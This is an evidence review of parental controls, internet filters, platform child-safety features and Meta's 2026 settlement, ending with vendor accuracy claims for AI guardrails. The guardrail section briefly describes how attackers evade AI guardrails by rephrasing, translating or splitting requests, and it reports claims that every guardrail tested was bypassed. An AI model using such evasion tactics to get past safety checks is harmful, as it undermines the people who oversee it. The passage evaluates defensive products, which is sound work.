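Age is a better reason to doubt the European benefit. In the survey, 29 percent of parents of 11-year-olds used a filter, compared with 15 percent of parents of 16-year-olds. The share of children who had seen sexual material rose from 7.5 percent at 11 to 35.4 percent at 16. Children with filters were therefore younger on average and would have seen less even without them. A rough calculation from the published percentages, assuming equal numbers of children at each age, suggests that age alone accounts for about 3 of the 6.7 points. If filters caused the rest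 of the difference, nearly 30 households would need to use one to prevent one child from seeing sexual material. Some of the rest may instead reflect differences between countries, since the comparison pools 25 countries.

### The preregistered British study

The second half of the 2018 paper reports a new survey of 1,004 adolescents aged 14 and 15 in England, Scotland and Wales, and their caregivers. Przybylski and Nash preregistered the survey, filing their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. They asked about the past six months and about filters from both broadband and mobile providers. About half of the families used such filters.

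| Material seen in the past six months | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 36.2% | 32.3% |
| Someone's "private parts" | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| People having sex | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Sex in a violent way | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Any of these | 39.1% | 39.4% |

Overall, 178 of 455 adolescents without a filter had seen some kind of sexual material, as had 191 of 485 with one, or about 39 percent of each group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points lower in the filtered group to 6.5 points higher. It excludes the ten-point benefit that the researchers had set as their threshold and, narrowly, the European gap of 6.7 points. The three or four points that remain of that gap after a rough adjustment for age are well within the interval.

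The proportional comparison is less favorable to filters. Exposure to sexual material was much more common among these British teenagers than in the European sample, so if filters had cut it by the same 29 percent, the gap between teenagers with and without filters would have been about 11 percentage points. The British data are hard to reconcile with a gap that large.

One result was clearly the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Among adolescents with filters, 64 of 470 had seen violent pornography, about twice the rate among those without (31 of 444). Chance is not a very convincing explanation, because a difference this large would be unusual even allowing for five comparisons. It is also hard to see how a filter would steer teenagers towards violent pornography without affecting how many see people having sex. But a parent who discovers that a 14-year-old has been watching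 violent material has an obvious reason to turn on a filter, and the survey could not show which happened first. If selection explains this result, it may have distorted the favourable European result too.

### No effect shown, or no effect?

The British data make it unlikely that filters greatly benefit 14- and 15-year-olds, unless much of the benefit was masked because worried parents were more likely to use filters. The data do not rule out a benefit of a few points, so they do not support Przybylski and Nash's conclusion that filters are "entirely ineffective". Neither of the two British studies covers children under 12.

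Misreporting widens the range of possible benefits further. If the British parents reported their filters no more accurately than the American families of 1999, the measured gap would again be only two-thirds of the real one, and the results would be compatible with a benefit of up to nine points rather than six. Adolescents may misreport as well. If a third of those who had seen sexual material denied it, in both groups, a real gap of 10 points would show up as 6.7. Nobody knows how large these errors were, and the researchers recommended that future studies check by technical means whether a filter is running and what the adolescent has opened.

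To change a teenager's answer to the survey question, a filter also has to block every pornographic page the teenager would otherwise have seen. Suppose a filter blocks 90 percent of such pages, as the better ones did in the accuracy tests, and a teenager would otherwise have come across ten in six months. The chance that the filter blocks all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The other 65 percent of such teenagers would still see at least one page and have to answer yes. They would see far fewer pages on average than without the filter, but a yes-or-no question doesn't measure that. This may partly explain why filters that block most test pages seem to make so little difference in surveys.

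The 2018 questions did not separate accidental from deliberate viewing. They would also have counted nude scenes in ordinary films and pictures on health sites, which a filter may be right to let through. The American surveys that asked about unwanted exposure gave better results for filters, by the young people's own account. This may be because filters prevent accidental exposure more easily than they stop determined teenagers. But the American data date from 1999 and 2005, so the difference may have more to do with how people used the internet then.

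None of this is evidence that filters work. Anyone who wants schools, families or taxpayers to pay for them should be able to point to a benefit, and the best-designed of these surveys did not find one. In 2017, Przybylski and Nash proposed settling the question with a randomised trial among households signing up for internet service. Chance would decide who received a filter, so the groups would not differ systematically in the parents' worries or the children's ages.

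### A review of 40 studies

The wider evidence is thin. For a systematic review published in 2023, reviewers searched five databases in March 2021 for studies of families' experience of parental controls since 2010, and 40 met their criteria. Of the 30 that reported on outcomes, 17 found benefits, 12 found no change, 6 found that children lost opportunities such as socialising online, and 8 found adverse effects such as family conflict or loss of trust. Some studies are counted more than once because they found several kinds of outcome.

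The 17–12 count is weak evidence for parental controls because it gives a survey of thousands of families the same weight as interviews with a dozen. It also includes the 2018 paper by Przybylski and Nash on both sides, once for Europe and once for Britain. Twenty of the 30 studies were surveys, so the problems of timing and family differences affect most of the evidence. The benefits were also generally small.

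Four of the 17 favourable studies concern pornography or other sexual content. The first is the European analysis by Przybylski and Nash. In the second, pupils at an Australian boys' school saw much less pornography after the school introduced a parental control app, but the school had also started teaching media literacy and increased its punishments for viewing pornography on its network. The third is a survey of 350 teenagers in Bangladesh. The fourth is an analysis of Google Play reviews of safety apps, in which some users praised the apps for filtering pornography. Parents who are satisfied with an app may be right, but they usually can't know what it missed.

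Some of the favourable studies have little to do with software. For *The Effect of Parental Control on Cyber-Victimization in Adolescence*, Álvarez-García, Núñez and colleagues (2019) gave questionnaires to 3,360 Spanish pupils aged 11 to 18, and the reviewers counted the results as a benefit of parental controls. The paper's sample questions are about whether parents have set rules for internet use and whether they look at the screen while the child is online, so the results are little help in deciding whether to buy a filter. Pupils with stricter parents were slightly less likely to suffer online aggression, with correlations of 0.07 for restrictions and 0.09 for supervision. Álvarez-García and colleagues describe the protective effect as limited and indirect.

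The results here also depend on who answers the questions. In a Russian survey of 12- to 17-year-olds and their parents, the parents reported that children with parental controls saw less violent, hateful and otherwise harmful content. The children reported fewer such effects. In the 1999 American survey, by contrast, filters looked better in the children's answers than in the parents'. Parents may overestimate a tool they have chosen, or children may keep quiet about what they see, and researchers can't tell which from a questionnaire.

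The studies that found no change also have limits. One followed 251 American girls aged 14 to 17 and found no reduction in risk from parental control software, although parents' other efforts to keep them safe were associated with less exposure to sexual content. The review's text gives this study the same reference number as a Chilean experiment, but the appendix shows that they are separate. The Chilean study is the only randomised experiment among the 40, and it also found no significant effect from downloading the software.

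The evidence of adverse effects comes largely from interviews and app reviews, in which children and parents complained of conflict, mistrust and lost privacy. These sources can show that such problems occur but not how often, since people with a grievance are more likely to write a review. One Latvian study followed 261 children aged 8 to 11 for a year and found that parental controls predicted later compulsive internet use. The researchers who reviewed this evidence repeat the study's explanation that overly strict parenting was to blame. Parents may equally have turned to controls because their children were already having trouble logging off.

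The reviewers concluded that the research does not support parental controls as a solution on their own, and this follows from the evidence. They also concluded that the controls seem to work best in families that discuss the rules openly. That is plausible, but it rests on the same kinds of surveys and interviews as the rest of the evidence, and the reviewers acknowledge that it needs more research.

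### Larger studies of parents' rules

Several publications from 2025 and 2026 use bigger samples or better measurements, but they cover everything parents do to manage their children's media use, known as parental mediation. Filters are at most a small part of this. *Parental mediation and the use of social networks*, a systematic review from 2025, found mixed results for restrictive parenting. In two of its studies, adolescents with more restrictions were less likely to be aggressive online, while a third found no link. Another study found that adolescents with more restrictions had more contact with strangers, which is again what one would expect if parents tighten the rules after a scare.

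*Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (Wang, 2026) summarises two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The first, covering 52 studies with 74,159 participants, found that restrictions did more to reduce screen time, while talking with children about media and using it together did more to reduce risks such as cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content. The second, covering 88 studies published between 2008 and 2024, concluded that no single approach suits every purpose. If these findings are right, a parent worried about pornography may gain more from a conversation than from a rule, but the findings don't show what a filter would add to either.

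A recent American study shows that better measurement is possible. In *Longitudinal patterns of digital parenting restrictions and adolescent screen use*, Lopez, Lopez-Flores and colleagues (2026) followed 8,089 adolescents through three yearly visits, from an average age of about 13 to about 15. They sorted families by how strictly the parents managed screens, for instance at meals and at bedtime. For some of the adolescents, they also had data from an app that recorded how long an Android phone was in use or how many keys the owner pressed. Earlier work on the same group found that they underestimated their phone use by more than two hours a day, so any study that relies on what adolescents remember or admit may be inaccurate.

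Adolescents in the strictest families reported on questionnaires 56 fewer minutes of screen time a day than those in the most lenient, and the app also logged 286 fewer keystrokes a day. Lopez and colleagues measured how much the adolescents used their devices, not what they saw, so the study cannot show whether strict parents kept them away from harmful material. The study does support the suspicion that parents' influence fades. The strictest group shrank from 47 percent of families to 25 percent over the two years, and the difference in screen time between strict and lenient homes narrowed as the adolescents grew older.

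## Why an available tool may not protect

A filter that scores well in a laboratory can protect a child only if a parent knows about it, installs it and sets it correctly. It must also cover the devices the child uses and the harms the parent is worried about, and keep working when the child tries to get round it. Some families drop out at each step. If four out of five got past each of these six steps, only about a quarter (0.8 to the sixth power) would end up with working protection. The real shares are often lower. In a large randomised experiment in Chile, only about 15 percent of parents offered free help with parental control software took it.

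### Where families drop out

The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a committee hearing, collects evidence on most of these steps. Awareness is a problem partly because parents underestimate the risks and so have little reason to look for a tool. In a 2023 Microsoft survey, 74 percent of teenagers said they had faced an online risk in the past year, but only 62 percent of parents thought their child had.

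Take-up, the share of people offered a tool who install it and turn it on, varies widely with the kind of tool. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, 47 percent of American parents said they used screen-time controls on smartphones, 46 percent used controls on desktop computers and 35 percent used them on game consoles. Far fewer families use the supervision tools inside individual apps. In 2024, fewer than 1 percent of minors on Snapchat and Discord had a parent who used them. On Instagram, fewer than 10 percent of teen accounts had supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

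These figures are not directly comparable. The survey relied on parents' own reports, which may be exaggerated, while the Snapchat and Discord figures come from the companies and include teenagers whose parents don't know they have an account. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it. A parent can set a phone's controls once for every app on it, whereas supervision has to be set up separately in each app, and one American study found that teenagers use 40 different apps on average.

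Setting the controls correctly takes time and some skill. The psychologist Jean Twenge, who writes about teenagers and screens, described configuring the safety controls on a Mac as "a day-long exercise in frustration". Parents with less education or money probably find it even harder. Even a careful parent can choose the wrong setting when the labels are misleading, as with the Netgear router whose "Child" setting let through sites that its "Adult" setting blocked.

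The child may also go online where the controls don't apply. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60 percent of parents said their child under 12 used a smartphone, most often the parent's own, which is unlikely to have a child's settings on it. Age limits cause a similar problem. In a separate survey of about 10,000 adolescents aged 11 to 15, nearly two-thirds of those under 13 used social media, although the main platforms set a minimum age of 13. Many of them presumably gave a false age, and a platform will not apply its protections for teenagers to a 12-year-old registered as 18.

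Controls may also cover the wrong harms. Parents' main worries, according to Pew, are predators, sexually explicit content and cyberbullying, but the most common tools offer little more than time limits and website blocking. A stranger might approach a child in a game's chat, then move to Discord and later Instagram, and a parent supervising only one of the three would see only part of the contact. Researchers have largely neglected this mismatch too. None of the 40 studies in the 2023 review matched parents' reasons for using controls with the outcomes it measured.

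Finally, teenagers try to get round the controls. The California paper cites a 2024 report by the British regulator Ofcom in which 40 percent of teenagers had taken steps to evade their parents' supervision and 68 percent knew of ways to do it. Some of these attempts will have failed, and the supervision included more than software. Still, a tool that depends on a teenager's cooperation is likely to lose some of its effect within months of being installed, and the parent may not notice.

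### The experiment in Chile

Surveys can show how many families drop out but not what would have happened if more of them had used the tools. Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2020) came closer to finding out in *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use* by randomly choosing which families to offer help with parental control software.

The families were taking part in a Chilean government programme that gave laptops to seventh-graders from poor households who had good grades. Some of the children also received a year of free internet access. In late 2013 the researchers recruited 7,707 of these children's parents by telephone. Demand for control seemed high, since more than three-quarters of the parents said their child used the internet too much or that they wanted to control the child's internet use better.

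For 14 weeks, mostly during the summer holidays, the researchers sent every parent a weekly text message expressing the hope that the child was making good use of the laptop. One group received only this message. A second group was also told how many megabytes the child had downloaded in a recent week, and whether this was more than, similar to or less than a typical child's total. For a third group, the message also mentioned the parental control program in Windows 8, the laptop's operating system, and gave a number to call for help with it. A fourth group received both additions.

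The internet provider recorded how much data each household used every day, so the results did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. The group that received only the reminder used an average of 169 megabytes a day, and the researchers compared the other groups with it:

| Weekly message | Families | Installed the software with the researchers' help | Difference in daily data use |
|---|---|---|---|
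| Reminder only | 1,928 | None | (comparison group) |
| Reminder and child's data use | 1,927 | None | 13.8 MB less |
| Reminder and offer of help with software | 1,928 | 13.5% | 1.4 MB less |
| Reminder, data use and offer of help | 1,924 | 15.6% | 12.2 MB less |

Telling parents how much their child used the internet reduced that use by 6 to 10 percent, depending on the analysis. When Gallego and colleagues pooled the two groups that received this information, the reduction was about 12 megabytes, or 7 percent, which they estimate at seven minutes a day. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 22 megabytes, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The reduction lasted for at least the 12 weeks after the messages stopped.

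The timing suggests that the information itself made the difference. When a message said that the child had used more than a typical child, use fell by 28 megabytes between the day before the message and the day after. When the message said that use was typical or lower, use did not fall. If a family's first message was reassuring in this way, the child's use rose over the next few days. Parents who received the information were also slightly more likely to report punishing their child over computer use, and slightly more likely to report discussing it calmly.

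The effect was larger in single-parent families, at 26 megabytes compared with 4 in other families. It was also larger among parents who were more involved in their child's schooling, while the children of less involved parents showed no significant reduction. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because they split the sample into smaller groups. They do make sense, though, because a parent who is out at work learns more from the message but still has to act on it.

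Whether the messages arrived on a predictable day mattered about as much as the information. Half the families in each group received them on the same day every week, and the other half on a random day. Use was about 13 megabytes a day lower in the random-day half. Parents may stop paying attention to a message that arrives every Monday, which could also be a problem for products that send parents weekly summaries.

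The offer of help with the software had no significant effect. Across the two groups that received it, use was 0.09 megabytes a day higher than it would otherwise have been, a negligible difference. About 98 percent of parents in the software-only group received at least one message, but only 13.5 percent installed the software with the researchers' help. Many of the others may not have taken in the offer. Among parents who remembered receiving messages, about 60 percent in the software-only group could recall what they said, compared with 76 percent in the group that received only the reminder. Some parents may also have had other ways to control computer use, or lacked the time or confidence to call.

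### How low take-up dilutes an effect

The experiment compared all the families who received an offer, including those who ignored it, with families who received none. This is the right comparison for a randomised experiment, because parents who accept an offer differ from those who ignore it. But if the offer changes nothing for the families who ignore it, the average effect is the effect among families who installed the software multiplied by the share who installed it.

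Suppose the software cut internet use by 20 percent in the homes where parents installed it. With 15 percent take-up, average use across the whole group would fall by 3 percent (0.15 times 20 percent), or about 5 megabytes a day. The confidence interval for the effect of offering the software extends nearly 10 megabytes either way, so the researchers could not have distinguished that fall from no change.

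The experiment could have detected only a very large effect among families who installed the software. To lower the group's average by 10 megabytes, those families would have had to cut their use by about 40 percent, and even then the result would have been statistically significant only about half the time. The null result is therefore good evidence that offering this software by text message does little to reduce internet use across a population, but weak evidence about what the software does in homes that have it.

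For this reason, the experiment also cannot show that information works better than control software. The information needed no installation and reached nearly every parent, while the software reached about one in seven. Even the difference between the two offers is not quite statistically significant, by a rough calculation from the published figures. A government choosing between the two text-messaging campaigns should probably still prefer the information, but a parent willing to install the software learns little from this comparison.

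Gallego and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 564 parents they had helped to install the software. They compared each family's internet use on the days just before and just after installation and found no significant change. Families without the software could not have diluted this result, since all of these families had it.

Another weakness is that parents chose when to call, and the researchers warn that this choice may have depended on how much the child was using the internet. If parents tended to call after a few days of unusually heavy use, use would probably have fallen anyway, making the software look better than it was, but the researchers found no fall. The study could still have missed an effect, because it covers only three days after installation, when some parents may not have set any limits yet. Data use also varied enormously from child to child, so a few days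 of records from 564 families could miss a moderate reduction.

All of these results measure how much data the children used, not their exposure to harmful content. The researchers could not see which sites the children visited. A filter that blocked every pornographic site would have shown no effect if the children used the same amount of data on football videos instead, and a time limit could have cut data use sharply without keeping anyone away from pornography. The experiment therefore does not settle whether filters reduce exposure, which Gallego and colleagues did not set out to test. A trial to test that would need either far higher take-up or far more families. The required sample grows with the inverse square of take-up, so a trial with 15 percent take-up needs about 44 times as many families as one in which everybody installs the tool.

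### Platform features that fail when tested

Platforms can avoid much of the take-up problem by turning on protections by default in every teenager's account. But they may be moving in the other direction. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) describes research finding that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have shifted from default protections towards tools that users have to operate, such as parental controls. Default protections also have to work, and in 2026 Matsumoto, Béjar, Arar, McCoy and Edelson tested whether they do.

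Researchers at the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern University, searched the press releases and safety pages of the companies behind Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for features that the companies promised would protect young people, and ended up with 86. Their own summary, the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, calls the work the first independent audit of advertised child safety tools on the four platforms.

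According to Horváth's (2026) Hungarian article on the report, *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, the researchers created accounts between December 2025 and June 2026 for users aged 13 to 17 and adults over 25, plus one TikTok account for a child under 13. They used up-to-date iPhones and Android phones and no hacking tools. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* lists the three situations they imitated: a child using the platform normally, a teenager trying to get round a restriction, and an adult with bad intentions trying to get past a teenager's protections.

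A feature passed only if it did what the company said and a child could realistically find and use it. Of the 86 features, 35 passed and 51 failed. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that nine of the failures were "missing", meaning that the researchers could not trigger them. Another 34 were "broken", because they did not provide the promised protection or were trivially easy to get round, and 12 of these were also "buried" in the settings. The remaining eight worked but were buried where the researchers thought few children would find them.

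The results by platform, as Horváth gives them, were:

| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |

These rates don't rank the platforms by safety, because a reminder to take a break counts as much as a barrier against adult strangers, and a platform that promised nothing would have no failures. Snapchat's rate is also based on only 11 features.

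Some kinds of feature failed more often than others. Every feature meant to prevent bullying or other bad behaviour between users failed, on all four platforms, and only a third of the tools against compulsive use passed. Many search restrictions relied on lists of banned words, so a small misspelling was enough to get past them. Casinos with invented brand names get past keyword filters in the same way. Instagram's search bar suggested misspelled versions of a restricted term. After a teenager's account searched TikTok for material on eating disorders and self-harm, the app recommended similar searches.

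The features that passed tended to need no action from the child. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private from the start. TikTok puts children who sign up as under 13 into a version where they can watch videos but cannot search, comment or send messages. Edelson concluded that companies should make the safest settings the default and, for the youngest users, remove a risky service instead of building "a fence or a guardrail around it". This fits the evidence on take-up, although removing a service for the youngest users only protects children who give their real age.

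Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports that the companies disputed the findings. Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said that it misrepresented features or gave no evidence for its claims in most cases. TikTok said its internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended. YouTube pointed out that 84 percent of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence. That figure measures parents' satisfaction, and the researchers had not tested those tools.

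Snapchat objected that the researchers had deliberately tried to bypass its protections, which typical users do not do. This is a reasonable objection to some of the tests, but not to those of protection from adult strangers, since an adult looking for children to contact will try to bypass the protections. The researchers could use an adult account to find a teenager's account and send it messages. Once the teenager accepted the friend request, the earlier messages appeared without warning.

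Some of the disagreement is about what the companies had promised. Instagram stops adults from starting a private conversation with a teenager who doesn't follow them, but if the teenager writes first, the adult can reply. The researchers thought this compromised the protection, while Meta said a teenager who writes first wants to connect. Meta also said its prompt to reconsider an unkind comment does not appear when users follow each other. If so, the feature may work as designed but will not help much with bullying among classmates who follow one another.

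Meta's best argument concerns the nine features counted as missing. It suggested that the researchers never saw a warning screen for sensitive content because no sensitive content had appeared in their feeds. A test account can fail to trigger a feature that works. But even if all nine worked, 42 of the 86 features, almost half, would still have failed. If the eight buried features also counted as successes, the failure rate would be 40 percent.

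The researchers were independent of the platforms but not neutral. The Heat Initiative, which campaigns for stricter accountability for technology companies, supported the work, and Béjar is a Meta whistleblower. He and academics from the same two universities had also worked with campaign groups on an earlier test of Instagram. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the safety tools in that test were ineffective and 17 percent worked as Meta described. Because the researchers were not neutral, it helps that *The New York Times* replicated many of the later results, according to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026). The newspaper replicated the Snapchat results nearly a month after the researchers had reported them to the company. By late June TikTok had removed the harmful search suggestions,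 but a few searches about dieting still filled a teenager's suggested content with posts celebrating extreme thinness.

The researchers did not test controls that require a linked parent's account, such as TikTok's Family Pairing, so the 59 percent overall failure rate does not directly measure how well parental controls work. Teenagers could dismiss the reminders in the tests, but YouTube and Meta both say that teenagers cannot dismiss time limits set by their parents. If so, supervision fixes that weakness, but only for the small share of teenagers whose parents use it. The tests also don't show how many teenagers come to harm because a feature fails, or whether Meta is right that teenagers with its Teen Accounts see less sensitive content and receive less unwanted contact.

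In a proposed settlement with American states in August 2026, Meta agreed to changes that include stronger parental controls. Edelson argued that some of these changes may not reduce harm, in an October interview summarised in Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*

### Meta's own survey on supervision

Meta also studied whether supervision helps in Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Meta did not publish the survey, but lawyers for New Mexico obtained it for the state's case against the company, and a Stanford University psychiatrist described it to the jury. The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports that a third of the teenagers and a tenth of the parents reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms, and that parents' involvement had little effect on their children's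 problematic use.

The study's own wording, quoted in The American Bazaar, is more cautious. It reports "no association" between supervision and teenagers' scores for "attentiveness or capability", whether parents or teenagers described the supervision. Asking both was a good choice because parents and children often disagree about what happens at home. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could not remember anything specific about the project beyond its name, although a document seemed to show that he had approved it. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) makes the general claim that lawyers suing the company have cited its internal documents selectively to build a misleading story.

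As in the surveys of filters, parents may have supervised their teenagers more in response to compulsive use, which could hide a benefit of supervision. Supervision also includes much more than software, and compulsive use is a different problem from seeing harmful material. Meta's researchers should have been able to detect a moderate association with 1,000 pairs of parents and teenagers, but they could easily have missed a weak one.

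## What vendors claim and what would support it

Vendors of parental controls and AI guardrails mostly claim that a product has a certain feature, that it is accurate, that customers like it, or that it makes people safer. Each claim needs different evidence, and the last is the hardest to support. US law requires advertisers to have evidence for objective claims before making them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted against several companies that it accused of overstating what their detection products could do.

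### Four kinds of claim

| What the vendor claims | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The product has a feature | "Limits who can contact your teenager" | A test of whether the feature works as described on ordinary accounts |
| It is accurate | "Detects 98 percent of attacks" | Results on labelled items, with the false-positive rate, settings, version and date |
| Customers like it | "94 percent of parents find it helpful" | A survey of people who have used it, with the questions published |
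| People are safer | "Teenagers see less sensitive content" | A comparison with similar people who don't have the product |

Meta makes several of these claims in *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, its public reply to the lawsuits. The company describes its Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact a teenager and what the teenager sees. Anyone can confirm that Teen Accounts exist, but that doesn't show that they work. Duffy reported that more than half of the child safety features in the 2026 tests of four platforms did not work properly.

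Meta also reports that 97 percent of American 13- to 15-year-olds have stayed in the Teen Account restrictions on Instagram. This is weak evidence of approval, because teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, and people tend to keep whatever settings they start with. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), describes an internal Meta projection, which proved accurate, that 99 percent of teenagers would not use an optional feature for taking breaks. Together, the figures suggest that defaults matter a great deal, but neither shows that the restrictions protect anyone. The 97 percent presumably also leaves out 14-year-olds whom Instagram still takes for adults.

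The satisfaction figure comes from a 2025 Ipsos poll that Meta commissioned, in which 94 percent of American parents said Teen Accounts were helpful for parents. Meta says it asked how the accounts "would help" families, so some parents may have been judging a description rather than their own experience.

Parental control vendors often base accuracy claims on a laboratory's certificate, such as those Kaspersky holds. A certificate is better evidence than a vendor's own percentage because the laboratory chose the test items. But the standard for certification can change, as AV-Comparatives' did between 2024 and 2025, so parents need to check the certificate's year. Bark more cautiously warns that no tool is completely accurate, but this doesn't help parents estimate how many messages its app misses.

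Meta's strongest claim, made in January 2026, is that teenagers placed in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight. These are safety outcomes, which are the right thing to measure, and the claim may well be true. But Meta gave no figures and did not say which teenagers it had compared. If it compared the same teenagers before and after the change, other changes to Instagram could explain some of the difference. If Meta's own classifier decided what counted as sensitive, the comparison would leave out any sensitive content the classifier missed.

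The number of unwanted contacts a company reports also depends on how it defines them, as Meta itself has argued. A 2020 internal email put inappropriate interactions with children at 500,000 a day. Responding to reports of the email in February 2026, Meta said that its criteria at the time were too broad and had counted many harmless interactions, and that the number fell significantly once it improved the measurement. That may be right, but then a fall in unwanted contact is only informative if the company counted the same way throughout.

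Meta is unusually well placed to produce good evidence. When it introduces a new restriction to millions of teenagers' accounts, it could start with a random half a few months early, then ask teenagers in both halves what they had seen and who had contacted them. A small software company would find this much harder because it has fewer customers and can't see what happens to families who didn't buy its product.

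### Meta's argument against bans

Australia was the first country to pass a ban on social media for children under 16, which took effect in December 2025. Meta argues that its own approach protects teenagers better. The trade publication Marketing-Interactive reported that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, said "graduated supervision" was more effective than a blanket ban because a ban might push teenagers into less safe places. In a statement quoted by DW, Meta asked Australia to give the whole industry incentives to raise its standards "instead of blanket bans".

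Sinha made his case in July 2025 at an "Instagram Safety Camp" in Sydney, to which Meta had invited parents with large Instagram followings. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026) reports that the guests received scout badges and gourmet s'mores, then repeated Meta's message to their followers. Meta says it has held more than 40 events worldwide since 2024 to promote its safety tools, and that it clearly discloses all paid partnerships. The Tech Transparency Project campaigns against large technology companies, so it has reason to present the events unfavourably. But a parent who hears about Teen Accounts from a favourite influencer is still hearing an advertisement, and the influencer probably knows no more than other parents about whether the accounts work.

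The argument about less safe places is plausible, since some Australian 14-year-olds who lose Instagram will probably find a site with weaker moderation. But to support the comparison, Meta would need to know how many of them move, what they encounter there and how that compares with what supervised teenagers encounter on Instagram. The number of closed accounts doesn't settle the matter for either side. DW reports 330,639 on Instagram and 173,497 on Facebook, but some of those children may have opened new accounts, and others may be spending the time offline.

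"Supervision" can mean two things, which is part of the difficulty. Meta applies Teen Accounts automatically to every teenager it identifies, but a parent has to set up parental supervision, and few do. Even if parental supervision works very well in the families that use it, a ban could do more for teenagers whose parents never set it up.

Meta's own research gives little support to the claim about supervision. Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* reports that Meta conducted the Project MYST survey with the University of Chicago. The survey found no association between parents' supervision and teenagers' control over their use, and found that teenagers who had been through stressful events had more trouble limiting their use. Project MYST shares the weaknesses of the filter surveys, but a company that tells governments its supervision tools work better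 than bans ought to mention its own unfavourable study and explain why it finds the study unpersuasive.

### The August 2026 settlement

On 18 August 2026, a trial began in which American states accused Meta of designing features that encouraged compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. The two sides announced a settlement eight days later, and a judge approved it the next day. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, while PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* gives the states' figure of $17 billion.

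Most of the new measures will apply automatically to users under 18 in the participating states. Teenagers get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. Meta will also block most use between midnight and 6 am and mute most notifications during school hours. None of these limits covers direct messages, so teenagers can keep chatting after two hours. This keeps them in touch with family and friends, but it also leaves open a channel that bullies and predatory adults use.

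Meta must also strengthen its parental supervision tools. It will encourage parents to set them up and will notify parents when a teenager links a second account, interacts with a potentially suspicious account or tries to change a protective setting. The California Attorney General lists "enhanced parental supervision tools" among the terms meant to protect children's mental health. The states' willingness to accept these tools is not evidence that they work, since the settlement was negotiated and the trial ended before a verdict. The states also insisted on time limits that start automatically, so the limits apply even to teenagers whose parents have never opened the supervision settings.

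An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general, and the public will see summaries. The auditor's review of Meta's compliance could settle many arguments about whether a feature exists and works as promised, but it would not by itself show whether teenagers are better off. Meta says it will continue to measure how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences, and those figures would be far more useful to parents if the company published them with its method.

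In announcing the agreement, Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta makes much the same argument against bans. About $5.3 billion of the payment depends on those two companies adopting similar limits and making payments of their own. A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* in November supports the concern. KIRO 7's *Meta settlement may fail to curb teen social media use* (2026) reports that Instagram and Facebook account for only about 20 percent of teenagers' daily social media use. If the limits halved the time teenagers spend on the two apps, and none of that time moved elsewhere, their total use would fall by about 10 percent.

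### Accuracy figures for AI guardrails

Guardrail vendors sell mainly to companies and rely more on percentages. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* says that vendors routinely claim to detect 95 to 98 percent of attacks or more. It adds that many of these figures come from tests on public collections of obvious attacks, such as a plain request for bomb-making instructions. An attacker whose request is blocked will rephrase it, translate it or spread it over several messages.

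Mindgard says its testers have been able to bypass every guardrail it has seen, and that several customers found a large gap between the advertised detection rate and the rate in use. It sells AI security testing, so it gains when buyers distrust guardrail vendors, and it gives no figures for the gap. A guardrail that an expert can eventually bypass may still stop most casual misuse. But a buyer can easily check the criticism of the test items by asking a vendor for a few typical examples.

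Some claims are hard to interpret. When Amazon made its Bedrock Guardrails generally available in April 2024, it advertised that they blocked as much as 85 percent more harmful content than the protections built into the models. If a model already refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, blocking 85 percent more would mean blocking 111, which is more than the total. So the figure must either come from a model that refused fewer requests or mean 85 percent of what the model would have let through. "As much as" also makes the figure a best case, so a buyer's model might gain much less.

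### When the seller runs the test

In April 2026, staff at Beijing Caizhi Tech published *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares the company's guardrail, DKnownAI Guard, with three better-known rivals. They drew 1,018 prompts at random from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests. Annotators judged whether each prompt was a real threat, labelling 852 harmful and 166 harmless.

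| Product | Harmful prompts detected (of 852) | Detection rate | Harmless prompts blocked (of 166) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 | 96.5% | 16 | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 812 | 95.3% | 21 | 12.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 | 87.2% | 17 | 10.2% |
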